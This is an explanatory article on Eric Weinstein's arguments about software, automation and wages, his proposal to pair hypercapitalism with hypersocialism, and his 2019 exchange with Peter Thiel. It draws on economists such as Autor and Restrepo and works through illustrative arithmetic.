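# Eric Weinstein on automation, labor, hypercapitalism and hypersocialism

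## The 2016 essay on software, work and pay

Eric Weinstein (born 1965) is an American mathematician, investor and podcast host who earned a doctorate at Harvard in 1992 and later became a managing director of Thiel Capital, Peter Thiel's investment firm. Since 2016 he has argued that software will break the link between ordinary work and a living wage. His answer, proposed in 2017, combines freer markets for the most inventive people ("hypercapitalism") with support based on dignity and need for everyone else ("hypersocialism").

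The argument rests on some standard economics. The marginal product of labor is the output that one more worker or hour of work adds. If an extra hour in a bakery yields bread worth $30 after the cost of the flour, the baker's marginal product is $30 an hour. In the standard theory of competitive markets, the wage settles near that figure because an employer who pays more loses money and one who pays less loses the baker to a rival. Market failure means that a market, left alone, supplies too much or too little of something because its price does not reflect its value. A common cause is public goods, such as a national army, which people can use without using them up and which nobody can stop non-payers from using. Universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to everyone, without a work requirement or means test.

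Two terms from AI also recur in the debate. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be AI able to do practically all the intellectual work humans can do. Weinstein used neither term in 2016. He wrote about "today's flexible software", more than six years before chatbots reached a mass public.

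### Four coincidences

For its 2016 annual question, the website Edge asked scientists and writers which recent scientific news they found most interesting. Weinstein answered with a short essay, *Anthropic Capitalism And The New Gimmick Economy*. It opens by supposing that market capitalism worked only because of happy accidents in the developed world of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, that technology has since ended them, and that no other system has taken its place. Weinstein says the economic news would then look exactly as it did in 2016. The writer Cory Doctorow (2016), in *The Gimmick Economy*, enjoyed the fact that Weinstein, a director at Thiel Capital, did not think capitalism had a future.

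Economists, in Weinstein's account, work much as physicists do when a problem is too hard to solve exactly. They start from an ideal market with rational buyers and no friction, then add corrections to bring it closer to life. The method is sound as long as the corrections stay small. Weinstein lists four regularities that may have held, roughly, in the recent past, and that no known law enforces:

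1. A wage equal to the worker's marginal product roughly covers what a person needs to live at a standard that society accepts.
2. Price nearly equals value, apart from rare cases of market failure.
3. Prices and outputs move together closely enough that one number can stand for inflation and one for growth.
4. Growth can be both high and stable with little help from central banks.

The first regularity matters most to people who live on wages, and Weinstein's theoretical point about it is correct. A worker's marginal product depends on how much the worker adds to output and what buyers will pay for that output, not on the cost of rent and food. If pay has covered rent and food for most workers in rich countries, something else about those economies must explain why. Weinstein offers an analogy for the third regularity but no argument. He suggests that inflation may be more like temperature,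 which differs from place to place, than like one number for a whole economy.

The word "anthropic" comes from physics. Physicists who ask why the constants of nature suit life sometimes answer that nobody could have existed to measure constants that did not. Weinstein similarly asks whether people focus on market capitalism because it is fundamental or because they happen to have lived while it was possible. The analogy is loose, since people lived, traded and wrote about their economies long before industrial capitalism. At most, economists who grew up under one system are apt to mistake it for the general case. That is a fair warning, but it gives no reason to think that the lucky conditions for market capitalism have ended. Weinstein argues for that in the rest of the essay, with one argument about jobs and one about goods.

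### Loops and jobs

Weinstein begins his argument about jobs with the debugger, a tool that lets a programmer pause a running program and see which instruction it has reached. He divides every program into loops, which repeat with small variations, and "Rube Goldberg like" processes, which happen once. (Goldberg was an American cartoonist who drew elaborate machines for simple chores.) Weinstein writes that anyone who pauses a program at random will almost certainly find it in a loop.

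A simple example supports his claim. If a program has 1,000 set-up steps that run once and a 10-step loop that runs a million times, the computer executes 10,001,000 steps, of which 10,000,000 are in the loop. The chance that a randomly chosen executed step is in the loop is therefore about 99.99%. Yet the loop makes up only 10 of the 1,010 steps that somebody had to write, or about 1%. Software is powerful because repeating that 1% costs almost nothing.

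Weinstein then applies this picture to work. He sees most skilled jobs, including the professions, as loops in which a person trains for years and then does much the same thing every day. He argues that earlier machines removed low-value jobs and opened better ones, so the people who feared them were usually wrong. Software, however, threatens repetitive work at every level of pay. That leaves one-off work, and in a video for the site Big Think he gives founding a company and composing a poem as examples. He expects such work to stay well rewarded. But schools, which can teach repetitive expertise, have no proven way to teach ingenuity, and most people want steady work that can support a family.

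The 99.99% figure for running time does not directly apply to jobs, because it describes a program that already exists, in which someone has written down what to do on every pass, including small variations. Work can recur regularly without any such instructions. Suppose a doctor sees 4,000 patients a year and a rule book settles 95% of the cases. A doctor is still needed to treat the other 200 and to notice which 200 they are. The loop argument establishes that repetition is easy once somebody has written the loop, but not that anybody can write one for a given job.

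Economists built their main reply on this gap. Before AI, a computer could do only what a programmer could spell out, and people cannot spell out much of what they do well. A child learns to ride a bicycle by trial and error, without learning the physics of gyroscopes. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called such knowledge tacit, and the MIT labor economist David Autor has made it central to the study of automation. In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024), Autor writes that managers and professionals constantly use judgment on one-off cases, such as a treatment plan for a particular cancer patient. An oncologist's work therefore follows a repeating schedule but differs with each patient, so it does not fit Weinstein's division between loops and one-off work. Autor had earlier argued in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015) that automation also complements labor, raising output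 in ways that increase the demand for workers.

Machine learning has greatly weakened the tacit-knowledge reply, because a learning system works from examples and nobody has to state the rules behind them. Autor grants this in the 2024 paper, which describes AI as "remarkably effective at acquiring tacit knowledge" and able to support one-off, high-stakes decisions. Autor and Thompson argue in *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026) that this kind of learning separates modern AI from every earlier machine, and the nearest precedent they find is the work animal. Weinstein anticipated the point in August 2016 in *Is Technology Killing Capitalism?*, an 18-minute interview for the Institute for New Economic Thinking (INET) with the economist Pia Malaney, his wife and co-author. He extended the loop argument to deep learning, a form of machine learning that uses many-layered networks, and expected it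 to take over repetitive tasks of any complexity, including medical diagnosis. With enough past cases to learn from, a machine may also handle many of the doctor's 200 awkward patients.

The part of the economists' case that survives concerns the work left in a job after a machine takes over some of its tasks. Autor and Thompson compare two occupations that both looked doomed forty years ago. Accounting clerks lost filing and basic arithmetic to software but kept the difficult reconciliations. Fewer people could do the remaining work, so employment fell by 32% while wages rose by 39%. Inventory clerks lost the tracking and pricing calculations but kept the counting and stocking. Many more people could now do the job, and employment rose by 175% while wages fell by 13%. Across 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018, a rise of one standard deviation in the expertise an occupation required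 was associated with an 18% rise in pay.

The loop argument doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of clerk, even though the difference between them determined how they fared. But the data end in 2018, before language models and before AI succeeded at one-off work, which Weinstein had thought safe. Evidence from automating part of a job is also a poor guide to what happens when machines could do all of it. Autor and Thompson do not claim otherwise, and in one of their two scenarios for the future, machines eliminate the economic value of human expertise.

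They also give reason to doubt Weinstein's history. Early factories wiped out the handloom weavers and other artisans, who had spent years mastering a trade, and hired people for simple, grueling work rather than lifting workers out of low-value jobs. Working-class living standards took five decades to begin rising. So software is less of a break with the past than Weinstein makes it out to be, but the precedent gives no reason to think he was wrong about the danger.

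### From a lost task to a low wage

A worker who loses a task to a machine may still be able to earn a living from other work. Suppose a machine does for $5 an hour what a worker did for $30, and a decent life needs a wage of $20. No employer will now pay more than $5 an hour for that task. The usual reassurance is comparative advantage, the principle David Ricardo set out in 1817. Two parties gain from trade even if one is better at everything, because the weaker party can specialize where its disadvantage is smallest. An hour of machine time spent on one task can't be spent on another, so it pays to leave some work to people.

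Suppose the worker has a second skill, and the machine needs 2.4 hours to do what the worker does in one. That machine time costs 2.4 × $5 = $12, so an employer will pay the worker up to $12 an hour. The worker has a job, as Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage predicts, but $12 is still $8 an hour short of what a decent life requires. Ricardo's principle implies only that people do better by trading than by not trading, and $12 is better than $5.

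Work that no machine can do protects workers less than one might hope, because displaced workers compete for it. Autor describes how this happened in the computer era. Computers could not clean buildings, serve food or look after people, but workers who would once have qualified for clerical and production jobs moved into those services, and the added competition pushed down wages that were already low.

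A better objection is that the $20 figure will change. If machines make goods cheaper, $12 may one day buy what $20 buys now. How much that helps a household depends on what it has to buy. Machine labor may make clothes much cheaper but barely lower the price of a flat in a crowded city.

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, gives the wage argument a formal version. Restrepo defines AGI by cost. For every kind of work ω there is some finite amount of computing power, or "compute", written α(ω), that can do what one person does in a unit of time. Compute is finite at any moment and grows without limit over the years. The quantity of work done is

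X(ω) = L(ω) + Q(ω) / α(ω),

that is, human labor plus the compute assigned to the task, divided by the task's cost in compute. Because the two terms simply add, a worker doing automated work is worth the compute that he or she saves. In the long run the wage for such a skill s settles at

W(s) = A × CEU(s).

Here A is the value of what one more unit of compute produces, and CEU(s), short for "compute-equivalent units", is the compute needed to match a person with skill s at the most computationally demanding task they can do. In the example above, A is $5 per machine-hour and CEU is 2.4, which gives the $12. The old wage of $30 included a scarcity premium, which lasts only while there is some valuable task that the worker can do and machines can't. Once machines can do all of the worker's valuable tasks, the wage falls.

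Specialization cannot preserve the premium. If people kept some essential task to themselves, its output would stay fixed while everything else grew, and its price would rise until using compute for it became profitable. People can permanently keep only the work that growth does not depend on. Restrepo suggests arts and crafts, hospitality and possibly academic economics. Pay for that work stays below the cost of automating it, because otherwise someone would automate it.

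Wages therefore stop growing while the economy continues to grow, and labor's share of income tends to zero. In Restrepo's figures, about 10^10 people, each performing up to 10^18 brain operations a second, together perform about 10^28 operations a second. One estimate of the compute an economy might eventually have is 10^54. On those numbers, human labor would earn about one part in 10^26 of all income.

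Yet total wages do not fall in this model, which a reader of the Edge essay would probably not expect. A representative group of workers could always move to a zone without AGI and produce what they produced before. If markets are efficient, those workers must already earn at least that much outside the zone. The result applies only to total wages, so people with a particular skill can still lose heavily. It also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If the people in the zone need land or energy, they have to outbid the AGI economy for them. Restrepo thinks the resulting loss would be limited, because AGI would help expand those supplies too.

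Other models give results both better and worse for labor. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) starts from the observation that machines struggle with the seeing and moving that people find easy. If physical tasks stay costlier to automate than mental ones, labor can keep a positive share of income even as compute grows without limit. In *The Future of Work and Capital* (2025), the marginal product of human labor may approach zero as AGI capital accumulates, and the paper proposes UBI or a progressive tax on AGI to keep up demand. Much depends on how cheap robots become. But even Restrepo's more optimistic theorem sets a minimum only for total wages, whereas Weinstein's first regularity had also covered the wages of individuals.

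### Files as public goods

The argument about goods concerns the second regularity, that price tracks value. Weinstein argues that when software replaces an object with a file, it turns a private good into a public one. Listeners once had to buy a good recording from whoever pressed the vinyl, but an MP3 file can be copied perfectly at no cost. Governments fund public goods such as armies by taxing everything else, which works while public goods are a small share of the economy. As more objects become files, and as 3D printing lets people make things at home from a plan, Weinstein expects that share to grow until market failure is no longer the exception.

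A file meets only one of the two conditions the argument needs. It is inexhaustible, because one listener's use takes nothing from another's. But whether non-payers can be kept out depends on law and engineering, and passwords and subscriptions exclude them fairly well. Economists call this a club good, meaning one that members can share freely but non-members can be kept from using.

Weinstein used music as his example when the industry was near the bottom of a slump. Recorded-music revenue hit its low of $13.1 billion in 2014, according to Music Business Worldwide's *10 quick (and crucial) takeaways from IFPI's Global Music Report 2026*. Compact discs were still the main source of income then, and online platforms that distributed unlicensed music were a major obstacle to growth, according to WIPO's *IFPI looks at a decade of digital transformation in the music industry*. Spotify grew from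 15 million subscribers then to 263 million ten years later. IFPI, the industry's trade body, reports in its *Global Music Report 2026* (2026) that revenue reached $31.7 billion in 2025, up 6.4% in a year and about 2.4 times the 2014 low before adjusting for inflation. Paid subscription streaming brought in 52.4% of that revenue from 837 million users, who pay even though music files are as easy to copy as ever.

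Some of Weinstein's worry still applies despite the recovery. Those subscriptions come to about $16.6 billion, or roughly $20 a year per user. A subscriber pays nothing extra to hear one more song, so no price shows what that song is worth to anyone. IFPI's totals also measure industry revenue rather than a typical musician's earnings, and revenue can recover even if many people in the industry still earn less than before.

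AI is less like a public good than music is. The leading companies keep their models on their own servers, sell access by subscription or by the amount of text processed, and can cut off customers who don't pay. One person's use also leaves less for others, because every answer occupies chips that could be working on a different one. In Restrepo's model, that scarcity keeps wages above zero. Some developers do publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone can copy those files, but running them still takes chips and power.

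So the income from AI goes to owners whom a government can identify and tax. Restrepo's two suggestions for sharing it, a universal income and treating compute as a public resource like land, both depend on that income existing. The more likely problem with AI is that companies will earn plenty from what they produce but pay few people, whereas Weinstein feared that they would no longer be able to charge for it.

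### The gimmick economy

If capitalism's lucky conditions are ending and nobody has a replacement, Weinstein expects central banks and statistical agencies to come under pressure to sustain the illusion of a recovery, using whatever powers the law gives them. He calls this interim period the "gimmick economy" and thought it had already begun. As signs, he cited growth without wage increases, internet giants that relied on advertising and their users' data instead of fees, and doctors squeezed between expert systems and no-frills providers. He also cited quantitative easing, in which a central bank creates money to buy bonds, and the 2008 bank rescue known as the Troubled Asset Relief Program, though the US Treasury ran that program, not a central bank. In the interview with Malaney, he also mentioned cryptocurrencies, which might take some control of the economy away from central banks.

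This is the essay's weakest evidence. The 2008 financial crisis explains the bank rescue and the bond-buying without reference to software, and it explains much of the slow wage growth. Weinstein knew this explanation and rejected it. According to INET's summary of the interview, he saw deep shifts in the economy where others saw a temporary recession after a housing crash. But he names no statistic that would be different if he were wrong, and he gives no example of a doctored one. The opening thought experiment adds to the problem. If the news of 2016 would look the same whether capitalism had died or was still recovering from the crisis, the news can't be used to tell which is true. In 2019, Weinstein and Thiel disagreed about whether automation shows up in economic statistics at all.

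Advertising is the strongest of his signs, since internet companies turned to it partly because charging for files was so hard. Paid streaming has since shown that this difficulty was temporary.

The essay ends without proposing a remedy. Weinstein writes that capitalism and communism now resemble Thelma and Louise, the film heroines who drive off a cliff together, and that what comes next is "anyone's guess". In the Big Think video, he calls UBI a "first draft" of part of a theory that nobody has yet. He expects some hybrid that is more capitalist than the present system and perhaps more socialist than the old communist ones.

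## The 2017 proposal to join hypercapitalism with hypersocialism

In the Big Think video *Capitalism 2.0 Will Include a Healthy Dose of Socialism*, Weinstein called his proposal only a "hybrid model". The Portal Wiki's *Content by Eric Weinstein*, a list of his talks and writings, dates the video to June 4, 2017. In an interview with the journalist Sean Illing, which Vox published on July 30 of that year, he called the hybrid's two parts "hypercapitalism" and "hypersocialism".

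### What Weinstein proposed

The diagnosis Weinstein gave Illing mostly repeated the Edge essay. In a passage that the economist Arnold Kling quotes on his blog, Weinstein also adds careers to the list of lucky coincidences, because a skill learned briefly in youth used to last a lifetime. If workers can no longer rely on a skill to last, retraining helps them only temporarily and doesn't give them a new career.

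Hypercapitalism means radical deregulation, but only in "certain fields". It is meant to give a "minority of minds", the people capable of the greatest feats of creation, room to experiment and play. Weinstein expects the future economy to rest on what they invent. In the Big Think talk, he had spoken of a "tiny number of individuals" who could take over very complex operations and help the economy grow fast.

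Hypersocialism is for people whose work no longer earns enough. New Savanna's *Eric Weinstein sees the need for hypercapitalism linked with hypersocialism* (2018) reproduces a long excerpt in which Weinstein calls the population "a nation of souls" whose health and well-being matter on humanitarian grounds, regardless of what their labor earns. He says welfare must not deprive the most vulnerable people of the dignity that the workplace used to give them, and that people will have to take part in "socially positive activities". Some of those activities will earn too little for a decent life, so support based on dignity and need would make up the difference, and growth from hypercapitalism would pay for it.

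In another passage, quoted by one of Kling's readers, Weinstein mentions screenplays, books and inventions among the activities, and says nobody yet knows how to pay for the many that will not sell at a high enough price. He wanted to move a whole society from routine to one-off work, where he thought people had an advantage over machines. AI has since eroded that advantage, but the case for support doesn't depend on it. If payment is based on need and on what the activity does for the person and the neighbors, it doesn't matter that a machine could write a better screenplay.

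### Paying for it

An example with invented figures, not Weinstein's, shows how the money might work. In a society of 100 adults, each needs 20 a year to live decently. Ten produce 300 each, or 3,000 in all. The other ninety earn 8 each, so each falls 12 short, and the total shortfall is 90 × 12 = 1,080. Covering it takes 36% of what the ten produce. If the ten double their output and nothing else changes, covering the shortfall takes only 18%.

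Hypersocialism therefore depends on hypercapitalism for its income and provides the political peace that hypercapitalism needs. In an excerpt on the British opinion site UnHerd, Weinstein warns that the very rich are losing touch with people who earn by the hour, and that this could lead to the beginnings of a revolution.

The 18% figure depends on the assumption that growth changes nothing for the ninety. But new inventions may automate the work they still do, as Weinstein expects, and the standard for a decent life may rise as society gets richer.

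| What happens | Output of the ten | Shortfall | Share of that output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3,000 | 1,080 | 36% |
| Output doubles | 6,000 | 1,080 | 18% |
| Output doubles and the ninety earn nothing | 6,000 | 1,800 | 30% |
| Output doubles and a decent life costs 40 | 6,000 | 2,880 | 48% |

A rising standard is a problem for Weinstein because he measures need by what is "socially appropriate" rather than by bare subsistence. After output doubles, the burden stays below its original 36% only if a decent life costs less than 32. Growth therefore makes support easier to afford when the incomes of the ten rise well ahead of the cost of a decent life. At the start, each of the ten keeps 192 after paying for the support, nearly ten times the minimum of 20. If output doubles and the minimum stays at 20, each keeps 492, almost twenty-five times the minimum.

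UnHerd's writer questions the timing, since a universal income needs a great deal of money, abundant robot labor has yet to arrive, and Weinstein himself says growth is slowing. Weinstein would answer that deregulation produces the growth. That may be true of some fields, but he doesn't estimate how much growth to expect, and people whose wages have already fallen need the money before new inventions can generate it.

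### The missing details

Kling found the interview "a set of very interesting threads" and was frustrated that it didn't develop them. He couldn't tell whether to blame Weinstein, Illing or the editor. Weinstein had conceded much of this in the interview. When Illing asked what a hybrid of capitalism and socialism would look like, he began, "I don't think we know what it looks like." The admission is fair, but the plan's merits depend heavily on the choices it leaves open.

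Weinstein doesn't name the fields he would deregulate. Lighter rules on drug trials could speed up medicine while putting more of the risk on patients. Lighter rules on building homes could reduce the cost of a decent life, and in the example, lowering that cost from 20 to 17 would cut the shortfall by a quarter. UnHerd's writer took the plan to mean letting "the tech lords" do as they pleased. Weinstein's wording is narrower, since he speaks of removing impediments that are "socially negative". Someone still has to decide which impediments qualify, and inventors and their neighbors may disagree.

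Weinstein also doesn't name a tax. The two halves of the plan conflict here, because a tax that takes 36% of what inventors produce itself impedes inventing. A tax on land would discourage inventors less but might not raise enough.

Deciding who qualifies is also difficult because one-off work pays irregularly. Another of Kling's readers says that writers may earn a decent income only once in a while, and that some tax codes treat them badly. Suppose a novelist needs 20 a year and earns 100 in one year and nothing in the next four. Her average income meets her needs, but an office that tests need annually would class her as well-off in the first year and destitute in the other four.

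In the Big Think talk, Weinstein begins to answer the question of who should make these decisions. He complains that very few senators could solve a partial differential equation, and argues that technical people should make the decisions instead of working as support staff for those who do. He cites the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, where in his account the engineers knew the risk and the managers didn't understand it. Engineers were certainly the right people to ask whether the shuttle was safe, but how much the ten owe the ninety is partly a moral question, and skill in mathematics gives nobody special authority over it.

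### Mixed economies and basic income

One reader of Kling's blog bet that Weinstein couldn't explain how his hybrid differed from an ordinary mixed economy, in which markets produce most goods and the state taxes and redistributes. In *Socialists for Capitalism*, the legal scholar Andrew Koppelman (2021) defends such an economy. He thinks a capitalist economy is the most dependable source of the resources people need, provided the state assures everyone an adequate share. He would also drop the word "socialism" because he thinks it has too many meanings to be useful.

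The Nordic countries are the nearest working example. They are open to trade, and Denmark lets employers dismiss workers fairly easily while paying generous unemployment benefits. Taxes in Denmark and Sweden take more than 40% of GDP. But Nordic governments raise that money from nearly everyone, through taxes on ordinary wages and purchases, so most workers help pay for the benefits they receive.

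Weinstein's scenario begins with the failure of ordinary wages, so a tenth of the population pays to support the rest. That premise is a better answer to a skeptical reader than the terms "hypercapitalism" and "hypersocialism" are. He is in effect proposing a mixed economy for a country whose middle class can no longer fund it, with much freer markets at the top to replace the lost revenue. The Nordic record shows that open markets and generous support can coexist, but it gives much less reason to think they can when a tenth of the population provides nearly all the money.

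The proposal also differs from UBI because Weinstein expects people to do something useful in return. That condition makes it closer to the "participation income" that the British economist Anthony Atkinson proposed in the 1990s for people who contribute to society through work, study or care. Weinstein praised UBI as a sign that technologists were thinking about the problem when, in his view, Washington had no new ideas. But a cash payment alone would not replace what he thought people got from having a job.

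### Idleness and dignity

Critics who took hypersocialism for a form of UBI missed this condition. Hot Air's *Is this the future?* (2017), a conservative response published the day after the interview, asked why people would still try to support themselves if nobody expected them to, and whether society could support, say, the 15% who might choose to stay at home.

In the example, the direct cost of those idlers is small because their work paid little. If 15 of the ninety stop working, the shortfall grows by 15 × 8 = 120, and the cost rises from 36% to 40% of what the ten produce.

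The effect on incentives is more troubling. If support tops everyone up to 20, a person who earns 8 ends up with no more than a person who earns nothing. If all ninety therefore stopped working, the bill would rise to 1,800, or 60% of the ten's output. A UBI of 20 would remove this disincentive, because people would keep their earnings on top of it. But it would also cost the ten 1,800, since they would pay out 2,000 and get back 200.

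Requiring people to do something useful is a way to avoid the larger bill, so Weinstein does have a reply to Hot Air. But an official would then have the awkward job of deciding whether a screenplay that nobody wants to buy counts as a contribution. If the rules were strict enough to exclude idlers, honest applicants would have to prove their usefulness repeatedly and would lose some of the dignity that the plan is supposed to protect.

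UnHerd's writer, who would prefer a more modest capitalism and no socialism, liked the language about dignity but traced it to Catholic social teaching, the Church's doctrine on work, property and poverty, rather than to socialism. The comparison is apt because that tradition defends private property and holds that employers have a duty to pay workers enough for a decent life, which Weinstein's first regularity describes as a coincidence. But a duty on employers won't help much if a machine does the job for less than a living wage. Weinstein's plan moves the duty to society as a whole, which partly justifies his use of the word "socialism".

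Hot Air's writer also objected to dividing society into two classes, and compared them to the Eloi and the Morlocks, the two species descended from humans in H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine*. Weinstein worried about such a division himself. In another passage that Kling quotes, a friend tells Weinstein that an airport is the perfect metaphor for class warfare, because the rich board first and the poor file past them. Weinstein replies that the people in first class are the "fake rich" and that the real rich are in another terminal or another airport.

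Yet his plan would probably widen the distance. The ninety might receive money every month without ever meeting one of the ten. The best reply in the interview is about schools, which Weinstein accuses of making people uniform across all social classes. If ingenuity is more common than school results suggest, a different education could let many more people into the inventive minority. But he had no proven way to teach ingenuity, as he had admitted in 2016.

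### Voters and billionaires

Hot Air's last objection is that the ninety outnumber the ten, so they could vote themselves a raise every six months or elect someone like Hugo Chávez, the Venezuelan president, to seize everything. In the example, a vote to raise the minimum from 20 to 40 would take 96% of the ten's original output.

Weinstein's description doesn't rule this out, but his reliance on growth suggests a reply. The ninety live on what the ten produce and would suffer if they drove the ten away. If high taxes led the ten to halve their output, covering the original shortfall would take 72% of that output instead of 36%. Voters in rich democracies have usually understood this well enough to stop far short of confiscation. But they have also usually paid some of the taxes they voted for, which gave them a reason for restraint that the ninety would lack.

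Weinstein put more trust in the rich than in constitutional safeguards. Illing told him that the plan amounted to near-revolutionary change and doubted that politics could deliver it in time. In the excerpt at New Savanna, Weinstein answered that once the top creative class is free of harmful impediments, it will be able to choose whether capitalism changes by evolution or revolution. He hoped that the "enlightened self-interest" of billionaires would lead them to rethink work in a way that honors their fellow citizens.

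Weinstein based this on what he had seen and heard among the rich and powerful. He told Illing that several years earlier the powerful had stopped laughing about inequality in private, out of embarrassment and self-interest, and that few technologists wanted to be remembered as job killers. In June, he had gone further and said he knew nobody with a fortune of nine to eleven figures who wasn't worrying about the problem. By July, he was also calling the insensitivity of the truly rich the greatest danger. Both may be true, since the billionaires who talk to him about automation are not a random sample, but his plan also relies on the billionaires who don't.

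There is some precedent for elites paying to keep the peace. In the 1880s Otto von Bismarck, Germany's conservative chancellor, introduced sickness, accident and old-age insurance partly to draw workers away from the Social Democrats. But Bismarck could compel people to contribute. Without compulsion, social peace has the same problem as the public goods in Weinstein's essay, because a billionaire enjoys it whether or not he pays. If the ten agree to cover the 1,080 by giving 108 each and one then refuses, he keeps his 108 and the other nine have to give 120 each. Each therefore has a reason to let the others pay. A compulsory tax solves that problem, but only if the government is strong enough to collect it from the richest people in the country.

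The order of events makes this harder, because in Weinstein's account deregulation comes first and the creative class then chooses what to do with its freedom. The ninety would give up their protections before securing any support. They would also have less to bargain with than workers in Bismarck's time, because strikes lose their force when machines can do the strikers' jobs. A safer version would write the support and the deregulation into law together. Peter Thiel told Weinstein in 2019 that growth had to come first.

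## The 2019 argument with Peter Thiel about growth and redistribution

Weinstein launched his podcast, The Portal, on July 17, 2019, with Thiel as the first guest. In The Portal Wiki's transcript, *Peter Thiel* (2019), he calls Thiel his "good friend and employer" and says their politics are somewhat opposite. But they agree that science and technology have advanced slowly since about 1973, with computing as the main exception. To test this, Weinstein suggests imagining a room without its screens and looking for proof that the year isn't 1973.

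If progress happens mainly in software, someone can believe in stagnation and still warn that technology will take people's jobs. Software could replace a clerk without making the clerk's rent, heating or train fare any cheaper. But Thiel thought that stagnation made the warning doubtful.

### The productivity test

Weinstein told Thiel that he wanted deregulated capitalism, but that somebody would have to take care of "the median individual", whom he thought the market might no longer reach as machine learning improved. Thiel replied that Weinstein was too optimistic about technology. Robots that could do everything humans do would call for a serious conversation about universal basic income, but Thiel saw no such automation. He considered the question of automation identical to that of productivity growth.

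Labor productivity is output per hour worked. Large-scale automation should raise it, because people need fewer hours to produce the same output. But in 2019 productivity growth was weak. Unemployment was about 3.6%, which should have given employers a strong reason to automate, yet Thiel saw little sign that they were doing so.

He attributed the weak growth to most jobs now being in services that resist automation, and gave the examples of a waiter, a yoga instructor, a nurse and a kindergarten teacher. A sector adds to total productivity growth roughly in proportion to its share of the economy. If manufacturing productivity grows by 5% a year, manufacturing adds 0.60 × 5 = 3 percentage points when it is 60% of the economy, but only 0.20 × 5 = 1 point when it is 20%. National productivity growth can therefore fall by two points even if factories keep improving at the same rate.

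But this arithmetic also weakens Thiel's test, because rapid automation in one part of the economy may barely raise overall productivity. Suppose 20 office workers each produce $50 an hour and 80 service workers each produce $20. Together they produce $2,600 an hour, or $26 each. Over ten years, software lets ten office workers do the work of all twenty, and the other ten move into services. Total output rises to $2,800 an hour, or $28 each. Productivity has grown by 7.7%, or only about 0.7% a year. Yet half the office jobs have gone, and the ten people who moved now produce 60% less.

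If those ten found no work at all, measured productivity would be even higher, because the figure leaves out anyone who isn't working. Ninety people would produce the original $2,600, or almost $29 each. Thiel's test could detect robots that do everything, but it is a poor guide to whether the median individual is falling behind.

### What Weinstein conceded

Weinstein didn't raise this objection, and he agreed when Thiel said that the automation story had been oversold. He then asked about two threats that might still be real. The first was the threat to shop workers from online competition, and Thiel accepted that retail was under pressure. The second was the specialized neural network, a program that learns one kind of task from examples. Weinstein had learned from machine learning how much human work requires nothing like AGI.

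Thiel wanted to go through such claims one job at a time. Word processors made typing a less valuable skill, he said, but companies still employ executive assistants with somewhat different duties, and he wasn't sure there were fewer of them than there had been secretaries. He also argued that people had been predicting a great acceleration for 40 or 50 years, and that anyone extrapolating from that record should worry more about too little automation than too much. He admitted that the acceleration hadn't come yet but might still be "just around the corner".

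Conceding that people had oversold automation weakens Weinstein's case considerably. In 2016 he had presented growth without wage increases as a sign that capitalism's lucky conditions were already ending. If automation had been oversold by 2019, software probably explained less of that wage stagnation than he had thought. He can still argue that the country needs a plan in case machines take over the median worker's job, which is a good reason to design hypersocialism but a weaker reason to start paying for it.

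Weinstein was already cautious when he told Thiel that the median individual "might not be able in the future" to defend a position "needed for family formation". He was concerned with whether ordinary people could afford to have children while they were young enough, a narrower question than whether they could find any job.

### Workers with souls

Weinstein had explained the moral side of this earlier in 2019. About an hour and twelve minutes into the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Revolutionary Ideas in Science, Math, and Society*, Fridman, an AI researcher, asks him about job losses and universal basic income. Weinstein answers with a distinction from object-oriented programming, a way of writing software that separates what a thing is from what it has. He prefers to say that a human being has a worker and a soul, each with a claim on what society produces, where the old idea was that a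 human being is a worker. For a time, he says, the worker could earn enough to feed the soul.

He blames capitalists more than socialists for what happens when that stops. He says capitalists are "courting revolution" by telling people who can't earn a living to try harder. He is still betting on capitalism, but he thinks hypercapitalism will have to be coupled to hypersocialism.

In October he raised the same distinction with Andrew Yang, an entrepreneur running for the Democratic presidential nomination, whose main promise was a "freedom dividend" of $1,000 a month. In The Portal Wiki's *The Dangerously Different Candidate the Media Wants You to Ignore* (2019), Weinstein says that a Lamborghini has a radio, but it would be absurd to call it one. He wanted economists to treat a person as a breadwinner, a contributor and a consumer, who needs to be active even if the marginal product of their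 labor can't support a family. He told Yang that automation "may or may not get here".

Weinstein was "both positive and negative" about the dividend. He saw it as recognizing the soul's claim, which he called the weaker of the two, but he didn't want to remove the incentive to make a dream real. He suggested new financial products that would give women money while they cared for children or elderly parents and move the cost to years when they could better afford it. These could help a woman who will earn well later, but they would do little for workers whose pay never recovers, the people hypersocialism is meant to help.

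Yang complicated both men's plans by pointing out that unemployed men volunteer less than employed men, despite having more free time, while women with more time volunteer more and return to school more often. Money alone may therefore not lead men into the "socially positive activities" that Weinstein hoped for. But the comparison doesn't settle the matter, because unemployed men are often short of money.

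### Growth first or support first

When Weinstein proposed his hybrid of hypercapitalism and hypersocialism, Thiel told him not to expect to convert him on his first podcast. Thiel said there would be much more room for social programs if GDP growth returned to a sustained 3% a year, without fudged figures. Runaway automation might bring growth of 3% or 4%, but if a government introduced UBI and the automation wasn't happening, "you just blow up the economy". Thiel said that even a Marxist thinks capitalists have to produce things before anyone can redistribute them.

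Thiel didn't explain how the explosion would happen. A payment financed by taxes moves spending power from one person to another and doesn't destroy output by itself. Output falls if the taxes discourage work and investment, or if recipients quit jobs that machines can't do, such as waiting tables, to live on UBI. The size of that second loss depends on how many people quit, and Thiel gave no estimate.

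Yang's plan was expensive. Carnegie Council's *The Case for Universal Basic Income, with Andrew Yang* (2018) describes payments of $1,000 a month funded by a 10% value-added tax, a tax on what people buy. Paying roughly 250 million American adults would cost about $3 trillion a year, or 14% of the country's output in 2019. Households spent about $14 trillion that year, so a 10% tax on every dollar would have raised $1.4 trillion, less than half the cost.

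Thiel's objection applies less to Weinstein's proposal than to a payment for everyone. "I'm not interested in using social programs where markets continue to function," Weinstein said. Under that rule, support goes only to people whose work doesn't pay enough, so its cost stays low until automation arrives and then rises with it. Suppose five people in a town of 100 adults fall $10,000 a year short of a decent income. Topping them up costs $50,000. If automation leaves 50 people short by the same amount, the cost rises to $500,000. A payment of $12,000 to everyone costs $1.2 million in both cases, before taxes recover any of it.

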